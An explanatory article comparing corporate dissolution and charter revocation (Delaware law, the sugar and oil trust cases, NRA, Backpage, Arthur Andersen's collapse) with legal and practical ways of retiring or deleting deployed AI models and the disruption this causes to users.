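# Corporate dissolution and charter revocation as precedents for decommissioning AI systems

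## What is the comparison between closing a company and retiring an AI model?

Corporate dissolution ends a company's legal existence. The owners usually choose it, but a court can also impose it. In the most severe form, charter revocation, a state takes back the grant that created the company. Governments and developers now face a related problem when they need to take an AI model out of use after people have come to depend on it. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) compare the two directly and describe the state's power to dissolve a corporation as an off-switch that is already in place.

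### What a corporation is

A corporation is a person only in law. In 1819, US Chief Justice John Marshall defined it as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". According to Lumen Learning's teaching text *Characteristics of Corporations*, the prevailing view that a company is separate from its owners comes from that definition.

Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, anyone can form a corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation with the state. The certificate is the modern form of the charter, by which the state grants a company legal personality. The corporation exists perpetually unless the certificate sets an end date, and shareholders are not liable for its debts unless the certificate provides otherwise or their own conduct makes them liable. The corporation can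 own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The law also lets it wind up and dissolve itself.

Organizations were given legal personality for practical reasons. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality and AI, traces it from medieval guilds and church bodies to the joint-stock companies of the seventeenth century, and identifies its functions as providing continuity and limiting risk. A religious house could keep its land after its abbot died, and an investor in a trading voyage could lose no more than the money they had put in.

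### How a company ends

Companies usually close through voluntary dissolution. In Delaware, the board of directors passes a resolution to dissolve, holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it, and the company pays its state franchise taxes and files a certificate of dissolution. The Delaware Code also lets shareholders dissolve the company without the board if all of them consent in writing.

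In Delaware, charter revocation begins when the Attorney General files a complaint in the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, which can revoke a charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers. H2O's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), an open law casebook chapter named after the remedy's nickname, describes revocation as a rare response to severe and continual crimes. The Attorney General can choose whether to sue, but a judge decides whether to revoke the charter, on grounds that the statute sets. Alexander and Simon call the state's power to dissolve discretionary, which is too strong for Delaware.

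Under either route, the company continues to exist while its affairs are wound up. The company or court-appointed trustees or receivers finish its lawsuits, sell its property, pay its debts and give whatever is left to the shareholders. Delaware keeps the corporation in existence for three years for this purpose, or longer if the court directs, but forbids it to carry on its old business during that time. A company that uses the statute's formal claims procedure must also ask the court how much to set aside for claims that nobody has made yet but that are likely to surface within five years, a period the court can extend to ten.

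Liquidation means selling an organisation's assets and paying its creditors in a fixed order before it ceases to exist. When a company cannot pay its debts, either the company or its creditors can start the process by petitioning a bankruptcy court. U.S. Courts' *Bankruptcy Basics* describes the process under chapter 7 of the US Bankruptcy Code, in which a trustee takes over the assets, sells them and distributes the proceeds. Reorganisation, under chapter 11, keeps the business going. The company normally files the case itself and usually has the first 120 days to propose a plan for repaying part of what it owes. If the court confirms the plan, the company continues operating with smaller debts.

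Public authorities carry out the other two measures, resolution and debarment. Resolution is a special procedure for closing a failed firm while keeping its essential services running. A regulator or a dedicated resolution authority starts it, and it is best developed for banks. In debarment, a government agency formally bars a company from receiving government contracts or funds, usually for a set period. The company can still sell to everyone else.

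The term "successor entity" has two nearly opposite meanings. Delaware's statute uses it for a trust or receivership that exists only to finish the winding up, but in arguments about enforcement it means a new or renamed organisation that continues the business of one that closed.

### How a deployed model exists

An AI model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a first stage of training that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This is very expensive, but it produces a set of files that cost little to copy. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

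The developer, the organisation that trains the model, usually keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents. People use the model through an app or website, while other firms' software sends it requests and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. A company can also design a product, such as a customer service chatbot, that runs on another company's AI.

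Products built on an AI model depend on a service that somebody else can end. Kim (2026) points out in *When the Model Retires* that a programmer can go on using an old software library after its maker has dropped it, but every request to a retired model fails once its developer shuts it down. Kim searched the code-hosting site GitHub for changes that moved applications off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and estimated that 82% of them came after the shutdown date. This estimate doesn't show how many applications broke. Two people who read a sample of the changes classed 40% of the late ones as repairs to working products and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no fault. The search would also miss applications that their owners abandoned, since those would leave no such change to count.

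A developer can lose all control of a model's weights by releasing them for anyone to download, as with open-weight models, or through theft or a leak. In either case, the developer will in effect be unable to decommission what others build with the weights, according to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025).

### A ladder of measures

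There are several steps between leaving a model alone and closing the company behind it. The table lists them from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | What happens to the model | Nearest corporate counterpart | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict some uses | It keeps running, but some customers or tasks lose it | Debarment, or a court order against one line of business | Lift the restriction |
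| Withdraw access | Users lose it, for a time or for good; the weights still exist | Suspension of a licence | Restore access |
| Retire the model | It leaves service permanently; the developer keeps or deletes the weights | Voluntary dissolution and winding up | Only if the developer kept the weights |
| Delete the weights | The developer destroys its copies | Charter revocation | None, unless another copy survives |
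| Close the developer | It goes wherever the weights go | Charter revocation or dissolution, then liquidation; resolution if services must continue | Little, once the assets are sold |

In practice, restricting an AI model for some users can lead to its suspension for everyone. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's Claude models, and the company said this forced it to take the models down for all users until the government lifted the restrictions weeks later, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

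For Alexander and Simon, the important distinction on this ladder is between suspension and deletion. Suspension stores a system's weights and state so that it can resume, which they liken to quarantine or pre-trial detention, while deletion is permanent. Their argument concerns hypothetical future systems that the law might recognise as natural persons, and they judge that today's language models do not qualify. The distinction is useful even for systems without that status, because an authority can correct a mistaken suspension but not a mistaken deletion.

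Company law also makes some closures easier to reverse than others. Under the Delaware Code, shareholders can vote to revoke a voluntary dissolution within three years, and the company may then resume business. A company can also revive a charter that has become void, but not one that the Court of Chancery revoked for abuse, misuse or nonuse. Retiring a model and storing its weights is therefore closer to voluntary dissolution, while deleting the weights is closer to charter revocation.

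A deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, requires a company that wrongfully obtained or used data to delete the data and any models it built with it. The US Federal Trade Commission first used the remedy in 2019 against models built on data that companies had allegedly collected unlawfully. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how regulators and litigants have since invoked it against AI that causes harm through its use rather than its creation. Wilf-Townsend (2025) objects that the penalty can be grossly disproportionate, because it destroys a model even if only a little of its training data was illicit. Liquidation is only a loose corporate counterpart, since it passes assets on to buyers, while a deletion order destroys what may be the company's most valuable asset.

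Even dissolving the developer may not retire its model. A trustee in liquidation has to sell the developer's assets, and a buyer of the weights could put the model back into service. An authority that wants to end both the company and the model therefore has to order the model's retirement as well as the company's dissolution.

### Where the comparison is weak

A court can end a corporation by decree because a corporation exists only in law, and an official records the dissolution on the charter. A decree can't end an AI model in the same way, because the model exists wherever a copy is stored. The court can bind the people who hold copies, but someone has to find those people first, and some may live outside its jurisdiction.

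A closed company is also harder to restore than a model whose weights were kept. A company's contracts, people and assets are quickly lost, and reviving its charter does not bring them back. When the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2005, most of its clients and staff had been gone for three years. A developer that kept a model's weights can run the same model again, although the filters and tools around it may need rebuilding and customers may have moved to something else.

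A company and its model can each outlast the other. In Kim's data, most customers replaced a retired model with a newer one from the same company. Of the changes that named a replacement model, only 8% went to a different provider, and another 16% added a second provider alongside the first. Developers scheduled those retirements themselves, typically with a successor available, so the figures may be a poor guide to what would follow a sudden government order. An open-weight model can also keep running on other people's machines long after its developer has closed.

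Unlike a company, a model is not a legal person. It cannot own property, owe debts or appear in court, so any order has to name the developer or whoever else runs the model. *From Slaves to Synths?* considers the proposal to give AI systems a legal personality like a corporation's and concludes that the analogy fails in crucial respects. It notes that an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its makers, and raises the concern that a new liability shield would compound the problems that companies' limited liability already causes. A retired model also leaves no estate to wind up, so people harmed by a faulty model must seek payment from the developer. The effects of its use can remain in the organisations that relied on it. *AI Debris* (2026) lists biased decision-making and dependent workflows among the problems that withdrawal alone does not resolve, and proposes formal protocols for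 dealing with them.

### Three tests for a closure order

An order to close a company or retire a model can fail at different points. Suppose a regulator tells Larkfield, a fictional developer, that it will be ordered to retire its main model if it fails one more safety audit. Four hundred hospitals use the model to draft discharge letters.

The threat is credible if the regulator would still choose to carry it out when the time came. Larkfield fails the audit, the hospitals complain to the health minister, and the regulator must decide whether to go ahead with the order. If Larkfield expected the regulator to back down, the threat gave the company little reason to prepare for the audit.

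The order is enforceable if someone can detect a breach and stop it. It is simple to check that Larkfield's API no longer accepts requests, but much harder to learn whether an engineer who left in the spring took a copy of the weights, or whether a new firm with the same staff is selling the same model under another name.

Disruption is the loss that closure causes to people who did nothing wrong, in this case the patients and hospital staff. The order passes this test if they can manage without serious loss, which requires a replacement that works with the hospitals' software and enough notice to install it.

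The tests affect one another. Six months' notice would help the hospitals, but it would also give anyone who wanted to copy the weights time to do so. The more hospitals depend on the model, the less likely the regulator is to go through with the order, and Larkfield can foresee this.

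## When have courts revoked a company's charter?

Courts have long had the power to revoke a company's charter, but they have used it mainly against small fraudulent companies and businesses that had already stopped operating. The best-known attempts against large businesses came around 1890, when New York and Ohio sued members of the sugar and oil trusts. Both states won in court, but both businesses continued through new companies in New Jersey.

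### From quo warranto to the modern statutes

Charter revocation grew out of quo warranto (Latin for "by what warrant"), a writ that medieval English kings used to make people prove their right to a privilege of the Crown, such as holding a market or running a court. Anyone who could not prove the right, or who had abused it, lost it. Existing as a corporation was also a privilege, so the Crown could challenge it. In 1683 Charles II's judges declared the City of London's charter forfeit after the city opposed him politically. Parliament reversed the judgment seven years later.

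American states kept the procedure but turned it into a civil lawsuit brought by the attorney general. If the state wins, the court enters what older cases call a judgment of ouster. This can take away the company's right to exist as a corporation, or only a power it has misused. After a full ouster, a receiver normally winds up the company.

Modern statutes set out who can sue and on what grounds. They include section 284 of Delaware's General Corporation Law (Delaware Code, *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*), section 1101 of New York's Business Corporation Law (New York State Senate, *Attorney-general's action for judicial dissolution*), and California's *Corporations Code section 1801*.

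| | Delaware | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sues | The Attorney General | The attorney general | The Attorney General, who may act on a private complaint |
| Main grounds | Abuse, misuse or nonuse of corporate powers | Fraud in forming the company; exceeding its legal authority; persistently fraudulent or illegal business; abuse of powers contrary to public policy | Serious offences against the statutes regulating corporations; fraudulent abuse of corporate powers; five years of unpaid franchise tax |
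| Protection for the company | No suit for nonuse in the first two years | A right to trial by jury | 30 days' notice to begin fixing any fault that the company can correct itself |

California's statute also lets the court order "other or partial relief" instead of dissolution. In practice, judges elsewhere have looked for lesser remedies too.

Private citizens cannot bring any of these suits, and in Delaware their role has shrunk. Under the 2016 text of the Delaware Code's *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings* (2016), the Attorney General was to proceed either on their own motion or "upon the relation of a proper party", meaning at a private person's request. The current text mentions only the Attorney General's motion. Outsiders still have one narrower route, under the Delaware Code's *Failure of corporation to obey writ of mandamus* (2023). If a company ignores a court's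 peremptory command for 30 days, anyone with an interest in that case can report it to the Attorney General, who must then act.

The grounds for revoking a charter are broad, and many companies have arguably met them at some point. States routinely void charters when companies fail to pay franchise tax or file reports, and a company can usually get its charter restored by paying. Revocation for misconduct is much rarer, partly because of what judges have required the state to prove.

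### The sugar trust in New York

In 1887 the owners of about twenty sugar refining companies handed their shares to a board of eleven men in exchange for certificates that entitled them to a share of the pooled profits. This was a trust in the original sense. The refineries remained legally separate companies, but the board chose their directors and decided how much sugar they made. New York's attorney general sued one of the companies, the North River Sugar Refining Company, which had stopped refining on the board's orders.

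In *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co* (1890), the company argued that it had done nothing wrong, because it was a separate legal person from its shareholders, who had made a deal with their own property. Judge Finch rejected this for New York's highest court, reasoning that when all the shareholders and officers act together on the company's affairs, their conduct is the company's conduct. He was also unimpressed by the shareholders' resolution of November 1887 withdrawing from the combination. Three weeks later they agreed to sell all their stock for $325,000 to a man who passed it to the board.

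Finch's opinion set the test that New York courts still cite. The state must show that the company exceeded or abused its powers and that this harmed or threatened the public. A minor or technical breach isn't enough, nor is a wrong that affects only private parties. Under the old writ, the holder of a privilege had to prove their right to it. Finch instead put the burden on the state, because he regarded dissolution as "the extreme rigor of the law".

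The state met the test and won. The trial judge, Barrett, had ruled against the company in 1889. The judgment annulled its charter and provided for a receiver to distribute its property, although according to an interim ruling by Judge Daniels, the receiver could not sell or distribute anything while the appeal was pending. All of Finch's colleagues agreed to uphold the dissolution. The public lost very little, since the refinery was already idle.

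It also had little effect on the trust. Finch had deliberately not ruled on monopoly and decided only that companies could not form a partnership with one another. They had to stay separate or merge into a single corporation under the statute. The owners chose a single corporation, and in January 1891 they formed the American Sugar Refining Company in New Jersey instead of New York. New Jersey had recently changed its law to let one corporation own shares in another.

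Refiners made their profit from the gap between the prices of raw and refined sugar, which narrowed in 1890 and 1891. In Econlib's *Refined Sugar and the Sugar Trust*, the economist Frank Taussig attributed this to competition from a California refiner, Claus Spreckels, and not to the judgment. By his account, the combination then took Spreckels in, absorbed its larger eastern rivals and had almost sole control of the industry for five or six years after 1892. Its margins fell sharply again only when a coffee firm, the Arbuckles, built a refinery in the late 1890s.

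### Standard Oil in Ohio

Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, filed a similar suit against the Standard Oil Company of Ohio in 1890 and asked the state's supreme court to revoke its charter. The owners had transferred 34,993 of the company's 35,000 shares to the nine trustees of the Standard Oil Trust, whose main office was in New York, and the directors held the other seven.

In *State v. Standard Oil Co* (1892), Judge Minshall agreed with Watson on almost everything. He found that the company had in substance joined the trust, that the trust's object was a virtual monopoly of the oil business, and that Ohio's public policy forbade such combinations. When the company argued that it had made oil better and cheaper, Minshall answered that a monopoly could still raise prices whenever it liked.

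The court nevertheless left the charter in place. An Ohio statute barred forfeiture suits begun more than five years after the offence, and the trust agreements dated from 1882. Watson had pleaded that the state did not know about them until late 1889. Minshall ruled that the time limit applied anyway and noted that the state had not alleged fraud. The same statute allowed twenty years for a challenge to a particular power, so the court prohibited the company only from making and performing the trust agreement. To make evasion harder, it listed what would count as a breach, such as paying dividends to the trustees or letting them vote the shares.

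Ohio therefore never dissolved Standard Oil, and the owners slowly dissolved the trust themselves. *The Breaking Up of the Trust*, a chapter from the journalist Ida Tarbell's 1904 history of the company, republished by The Observatory, describes the process. Five days after the judgment, the company's lawyer wrote to the chief justice promising to end the trust but pleading practical difficulties, and the chief justice granted an informal extension with no fixed end. The trustees renamed themselves "liquidating trustees" and offered to exchange trust certificates for shares in the trust's twenty companies. At the end of the first year, 477,881 of the 972,500 certificates were still unexchanged, and the number was the same three years later.

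Tarbell was a critic of the company, but its own lawyer, Samuel Dodd, supports her main point. He assured the certificate holders that "the various corporations will continue to do the same business as heretofore". The same few people held most of the shares in each company, so they could run the companies together without a trust agreement.

In 1899 Standard Oil's owners moved control to a holding company, the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey. The holding company was the principal corporate defendant in the federal government's antitrust case, and in 1911 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order that made it give up its shares in the companies it controlled. The ruling came nineteen years after Ohio's judgment and depended on a federal statute that applied in every state.

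### Why the successor entities survived

A state can revoke only the charters it granted. New York could close North River and Ohio could restrain Standard Oil of Ohio, but neither could revoke a New Jersey charter. Revocation also leaves the owners with whatever remains after the company pays its debts, so they can put the same money and equipment into a successor.

The owners of the whisky trust stayed in Illinois and reorganised as a single corporation chartered there, the Distilling & Cattle Feeding Company. Despite the change of legal form, the state's attorney general still sued the company by quo warranto. In 1895 the Illinois Supreme Court affirmed the judgment of ouster in *Distilling & Cattle Feeding Co. v. People ex rel. Moloney*.

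An AI developer that expected to lose its charter could do what the sugar refiners did and move its staff and weights to a company elsewhere. To prevent this, a court would have to bind the owners and the assets as well as the company before the transfer took place. The Ohio court partly did this by listing the forbidden acts in advance, but it then let the company decide how quickly to comply.

### Smaller offenders and modern cases

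States had more success against companies whose whole business was objectionable. H2O gives the example of an Illinois medical college that sold degrees to anyone with $25 and lost its charter in 1899, although no court had found it guilty of a crime. A trial court revoked a Nashville baseball club's charter for playing on Sundays, but Tennessee's supreme court reversed the decision in 1912 because the offence was too minor.

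In spring 1998, New York's attorney general went to court to dissolve two of the tobacco industry's joint organisations, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute. Both were New York non-profit corporations, and the state accused them of misleading the public about smoking. The Council funded research, and the Institute lobbied. That November, the largest cigarette makers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states and agreed to close both organisations, along with a third, the Center for Indoor Air Research. The agreement also barred the manufacturers from re-creating the Council in any form and set rules for any new trade association. These terms bound the manufacturers that had funded the organisations, which a judgment against the organisations alone would not have done. The manufacturers kept their charters and continued to sell cigarettes. The closed organisations'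 files became part of large public archives.

Backpage, a classified advertising website that repeatedly carried advertisements for prostitution and child exploitation, is the clearest recent case in Delaware. Its companies were limited liability companies, which have certificates of formation instead of corporate charters. In November 2018 the Court of Chancery cancelled those certificates under a separate Delaware statute. According to H2O, the court held that the companies had abandoned the responsibilities that came with their legal status and "must be forever denied" its privileges. The judgment prevented the owners from reusing the companies. But because federal agents had seized the website seven months earlier, the case did not show whether a state would close a business that customers were still using.

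New York tried to dissolve a large, working organisation in August 2020, when its attorney general, Letitia James, sued the National Rifle Association (NRA). The NRA campaigns for gun rights from Virginia but is a New York non-profit corporation. James alleged that senior officers had diverted millions of dollars to themselves. In March 2022 a trial court dismissed her request for dissolution but let most of the case go ahead. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *New York Supreme Court Shoots Down New York Attorney General's Bid* (2022) explains the court's reasoning.

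The court applied Finch's test and found no injury to the public. If the allegations were true, the main victims were the NRA, its members and its donors. The state could help them by recovering the money and removing the officers, and it had already asked the court for both. The complaint did not allege that the NRA existed mainly to commit wrongdoing or that it could no longer do its legitimate work. Another reason the court gave against dissolution was that it might restrict the free speech and assembly of millions of members.

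The court also objected that the complaint treated the NRA and its leaders as the same, although some members had tried to reform the organization. This is consistent with Finch's opinion, because every shareholder and officer of North River had gone along with the trust, so the court had no innocent people inside the company to protect.

By contrast, the court accepted that consumer fraud could justify dissolution. It cited Northern Leasing, which had tricked people into unconscionable leases for credit card equipment, and also mentioned companies that are a sham or exist mainly to break the law. A developer whose model seriously injured outsiders would be closer to Northern Leasing than to the NRA in terms of public harm, but the developer could still argue that a fine or an order against one product would be enough.

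The rest of the NRA case went to trial. Virginia Law Weekly's *The Uncertain Future of the Corporate Death Penalty* reports that the state won. The NRA was found to have mismanaged its funds, and individual defendants owed large sums, but the organisation survived.

Even proven fraud on outsiders may not be enough for a court to dissolve a company. James also sought to dissolve Donald Trump's New York businesses after a court found they had overstated property values by as much as a billion dollars. The court declined in February 2024 because, according to H2O, it saw little risk of future fraud. It kept an independent monitor over the businesses instead.

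### Britain and Japan

British law makes it easier for the government to close a company. Under section 124A of the Insolvency Act 1986, a minister can ask a court to wind up a company in the public interest, based on certain kinds of information, such as an inspector's report. The court does so if it considers this "just and equitable". The company need not be insolvent, and nobody needs to have been convicted of a crime. In urgent cases the court can appoint a provisional liquidator, who takes control before the full hearing. The government's Insolvency Service uses the power regularly, mostly against small companies such as those running investment scams.

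British law also does more to restrict successor entities. A court can disqualify a director from running any company for up to fifteen years. If a company was insolvent when it went into liquidation, its directors generally cannot use the same or a similar name for another business for five years. These rules apply to the directors personally, which the American judgments of the 1890s did not. They work less well when the directors are abroad or act through someone else.

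Japan has used dissolution against two well-known religious groups. In both cases the order removed the group's status as a religious corporation, which allows it to own property in its own name and brings tax advantages, but did not ban the religion. Aum Shinrikyo carried out the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, and a court ordered its dissolution later that year. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the order in January 1996, reasoning that believers could still practise their faith without a corporation. The group lost its property, but many members continued to practise, and they reorganised and later took the name Aleph. In 1999 parliament passed a special law to keep them under surveillance.

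The Unification Church case rested on civil wrongs, not on crimes by its leaders. The government applied for dissolution in 2023 over donations the church had obtained by improperly pressuring its followers. The Tokyo District Court granted the order in March 2025. The Tokyo High Court upheld it in March 2026, which allowed liquidation to start even though the church could still appeal to the Supreme Court. Members may still meet, worship, recruit and give money, but no longer through a tax-exempt religious corporation, and a liquidator controls the church's assets.

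Losing legal status may matter less to a church than to a business, because people can worship without it. A commercial AI developer needs contracts, bank accounts and rented computing power, which are hard to arrange without a legal entity, but it can form a new entity in days. Aum's history suggests that an authority needs a separate order if it wants to stop the activity itself, or at least keep it visible.

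### Should revocation come back?

Critics of revocation worry most about the people it would hurt. Virginia Law Weekly notes that shareholders would lose money and employees their jobs, though many of them had done nothing wrong. It also discusses an argument from the *Cornell Journal of Law and Public Policy* that dissolution might be cruel and unusual punishment under the US Constitution. The answer could depend on whether a corporation is merely a creation of the state, which the state can end on whatever terms it likes, or a group of people with rights of their own, in which case a court would have to justify the harm to them. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

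Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, is the hardest example for both supporters and opponents of charter revocation. It has 91 felony convictions by Virginia Law Weekly's count, and a 2010 explosion on its gas network killed eight people. If repeated crime is ever a reason to close a company, PG&E is an obvious candidate. But it supplies electricity and gas to millions of people, and a judge would have to find another operator for the network before dissolving it. California's Attorney General can already sue for dissolution under section 1801, and changing the law would not make the decision to dissolve PG&E much easier.

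Another objection is that closure does not last. Polymer80, a large maker of kits for untraceable guns, shut down in 2024 because of the cost of lawsuits, and its chief executive reportedly said that it would return "in some way shape or form". The trust cases support this objection. However, an opponent of revocation can rely on either this objection or the worry about employees in a particular case, but not easily on both. If a business can carry on under a new charter, revocation achieves little, but most of the staff will keep their jobs. Staff lose their jobs when the business cannot carry on, which is when revocation works.

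Political abuse is a better reason for caution, as the City of London's case showed in 1683. An attorney general is usually an elected politician, and the NRA court was right to look closely at a request to dissolve an advocacy group that opposed the attorney general's party. Political pressure can also protect companies. Tarbell describes a letter in which Marcus Hanna, a powerful Ohio Republican and a friend of John D. Rockefeller, urged Watson to drop the Standard Oil suit and hinted that his career would suffer if he did not. The letter's wording was recalled years later, but Watson's reply survived in the official files. A later attorney general alleged six attempts to bribe Watson. Watson went ahead anyway, but revocation is not a very credible threat if it depends on an attorney general who will resist that kind of pressure.

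Free Speech For People (2015), an American campaign group, wants citizens and shareholders to be able to bring revocation cases without relying on the attorney general. Its Model Corporate Charter Revocation Act would let them sue if they allege three different corporate felonies within ten years. They would still have to prove to a court that the company had exceeded or abused its authority, and the court's powers would stay the same.

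This would deal with attorneys general who are afraid or unwilling to sue, but not with the reluctance of judges, which defeated the NRA suit, or with companies that reincorporate in a state without the act. It could also increase political abuse, since a company's opponents could get into court just by alleging the felonies. Requiring three convictions would be safer, but would make the act depend on prosecutors again.

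*Reconstituting Corporate Power & Accountability* (Braman, Gabaldon and Cho, 2025) also calls for states to use their authority over charters, but to change companies instead of closing them. It argues that companies treat fines as a cost of doing business and that federal oversight has become too weak to stop them. It proposes that states prosecute companies under state criminal law. A company that was convicted, or that entered a deferred prosecution agreement (in which prosecutors suspend the charges on conditions), would then have to do all its business in that state through a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. The state would write the terms.

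The proposal avoids two of the main problems with revocation. Staff and customers would not lose the business, and a company could not escape by moving its charter to New Jersey or anywhere else, because the condition would apply to business done in the state. One of the paper's hypothetical defendants is an AI company that lies to regulators about the safety of its self-driving software.

It is less clear that the new form would change how a company behaves. Directors of a public benefit corporation usually have wide discretion to balance profit against the public purpose, and in Delaware only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for getting the balance wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI have already adopted the form voluntarily, so for companies like these, any effect would depend on how specific the state's terms were and whether the state itself could enforce them.

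## What happened after Arthur Andersen collapsed?

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when it was indicted in March 2002 over the Enron scandal. Within six months it lost nearly all its clients and staff, although no court revoked its legal status or ordered it to close. Its sentence was a $500,000 fine and five years' probation. Researchers could trace where the clients went because public companies must disclose who audits them, but they know much less about where the staff went.

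### From Enron to the last audit

Andersen audited the energy company Enron. On October 16, 2001, Enron announced a $638 million loss and a $1.2 billion cut to its reported equity, and on December 2 it filed for bankruptcy. Andersen admitted on January 10, 2002 that it had shredded documents related to Enron, and the Justice Department confirmed a criminal investigation. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) describes contentious plea negotiations between Andersen and the Justice Department. When these broke down, prosecutors charged the firm with one count of obstruction of justice.

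A grand jury indicted Andersen on March 7, and prosecutors made the indictment public on March 14. The trial began on May 7, and the jury convicted the firm on June 15. Andersen stopped auditing public companies on August 31, about six weeks before the judge sentenced it.

A conviction threatened Andersen far more through the loss of its right to audit public companies than through the sentence. American public companies must have an independent accountant audit the financial statements they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Under the SEC's rules, a firm convicted of a felony cannot practise before it. A guilty verdict would therefore leave Andersen unable to sign the audits its clients needed, and a client that waited for the verdict risked having to look for a new auditor at the same time as many others. Even clients that thought Andersen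 was innocent had good reason to leave early. Each departure also made the firm less likely to survive even if it was acquitted.

Kohlbeck, Mayhew and colleagues (2008), in *Competition for Andersen's Clients*, counted the public clients that left Andersen each week. Fewer than 20 changed auditor in January and February combined. After the indictment, 20 to 40 left each week. The rate rose again when the trial began, peaking at 80 in one week. By July 1 only about 100 public clients remained. A handful apparently did not realise they needed a new auditor until the SEC told them in August.

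The timing doesn't prove that the indictment alone brought Andersen down. Many clients were in the middle of their annual audits in January and February, when changing auditor is expensive and difficult, so some that left after the indictment may have decided to leave before it. Andersen also faced civil claims over Enron. Deloitte & Touche, Ernst & Young and BDO Seidman each discussed buying its whole American audit practice, and the most serious talks, with Deloitte, were around the time of the indictment. Press reports at the time said the three firms were unwilling to risk taking on Andersen's liabilities. The civil claims might eventually have ruined Andersen even without a criminal case, though probably not within five months.

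### Where the clients went

After the collapse, Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), its investigative agency, to study competition among auditors. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) reports that Andersen audited about 2,400 American public companies when it was indicted. Using a commercial directory of auditors, GAO traced 1,085 of them that changed auditor between October 2001 and December 2002. Of these, 938 (about 87%) went to the four remaining large firms, known as the Big Four: 286 to Ernst & Young, 272 to KPMG, 221 to Deloitte and 159 to PricewaterhouseCoopers. The other 147 went to 52 smaller firms.

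Andersen's large clients had little choice of new auditor. Of the 86 with more than $5 billion in assets, 85 went to the Big Four, and the other, the telecommunications company Global Crossing, hired Grant Thornton. Among clients with less than $100 million in assets, 29% chose a smaller firm.

Many clients kept the people who had audited them. When no buyer for the whole practice appeared, Andersen began selling its American audit business office by office, starting on April 15 with the Silicon Valley office, which went to KPMG. In effect, each buyer hired a group of partners and staff, and paid Andersen about $100,000 per partner to release them from agreements not to compete. Kohlbeck and colleagues used press reports to identify the buyers, and found that Big Four firms took over 39 of the 65 offices that had served public clients, plus three specialised practices within other offices.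 The sales gave the buyers no right to the clients, but of the 253 clients still with an office when it was sold, 177 (70%) moved to the buyer.

Casella Waste Systems shows how much some companies wanted to keep their auditors. In May 2002 its board hired KPMG, assuming that the Andersen team in Boston that audited Casella was moving to KPMG. The team did not join KPMG, so in June the board replaced KPMG with PwC.

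In *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change*, Blouin, Grein and Rountree (2007) counted a client as following its old Andersen team if its new auditor had acquired the Andersen office that signed its last audit report. Of the 407 companies that moved to Big Four firms, 226 (56%) followed their old team. This is lower than Kohlbeck's 70%, partly because Blouin and colleagues also counted clients that left before their office was sold. They excluded New York, Chicago and Houston because they could not tell which firm had taken over the staff there, so their results may not hold for the Houston office, which had audited Enron.

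Companies were more likely to follow their old audit team if Andersen had been the leading auditor in their industry and state, or if their own accounting was aggressive. Companies with complex operations or a large outside shareholder were more likely to hire an entirely new one. Blouin and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between the cost of teaching a new auditor the business and the reassurance that an independent one gives investors.

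Switching to a new audit team did not clearly improve the accounts of Andersen's former clients. Blouin and colleagues looked at discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgement. Among companies with unusually high accruals, those that chose a new team still had high accruals a year later, while those that followed their old team to its new firm reported lower ones. This is only one measure over one year, but it provides little evidence that closing Andersen gave its clients better audits, if that was part of the purpose.

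In Britain, where Deloitte took over Andersen's practice, more clients stayed together. Abidin (2006) found that Deloitte kept 93 of the former Andersen clients (74%), while 21 went to another large firm and 11 to a smaller one.

### What the move cost them

Kohlbeck and colleagues also compared the change in audit fees from 2001 to 2002 for 674 former Andersen clients with the change at about 4,000 other public companies, allowing for changes in each company's size, debts and profits. Fees rose by about a quarter even for companies that kept the same auditor, in a year when Congress tightened auditing rules. The table shows how much more or less than this former Andersen clients paid if they moved to a Big Four firm.

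| Former Andersen clients | Number | Fees compared with companies that kept their auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Left early, before their office was sold or before April 15 if it never was | 279 | No clear difference |
| Moved with their office to its buyer | 177 | No clear difference |
| Turned down the buyer and chose another auditor | 76 | About 12% higher |
| Left after April 15 from an office that no Big Four firm bought | 142 | About 8% lower |

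Auditors usually cut their fees to win a new client, so these differences are more significant than they look. Companies that left an auditor other than Andersen in 2002 paid about 25% less than those that kept theirs, partly because some moved to smaller, cheaper firms. Most former Andersen clients got a much smaller discount or none. Large companies did worst. Those with more than $5 billion in assets that stayed with the firm that bought their Andersen office paid a premium of roughly 20%, although there were only 16 of them.

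Audit fees don't include the time a company's own staff spend choosing an auditor and explaining the business to it. Blouin and colleagues cite a GAO estimate that, when a change of auditor is compulsory, this time costs at least 17% of the first year's fee. In GAO's 2003 survey of large companies, 92% said the handover to a new auditor would be difficult, although most thought finding candidates would be easy.

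Andersen's collapse did harm, but companies continued to get their accounts audited because four other firms already did the same work to the same standards and could hire the people who knew the clients. An AI developer's customers might not have either advantage if the developer were dissolved. A rival model may behave differently in the same software, and the developer's engineers cannot take the weights to a new employer without permission.

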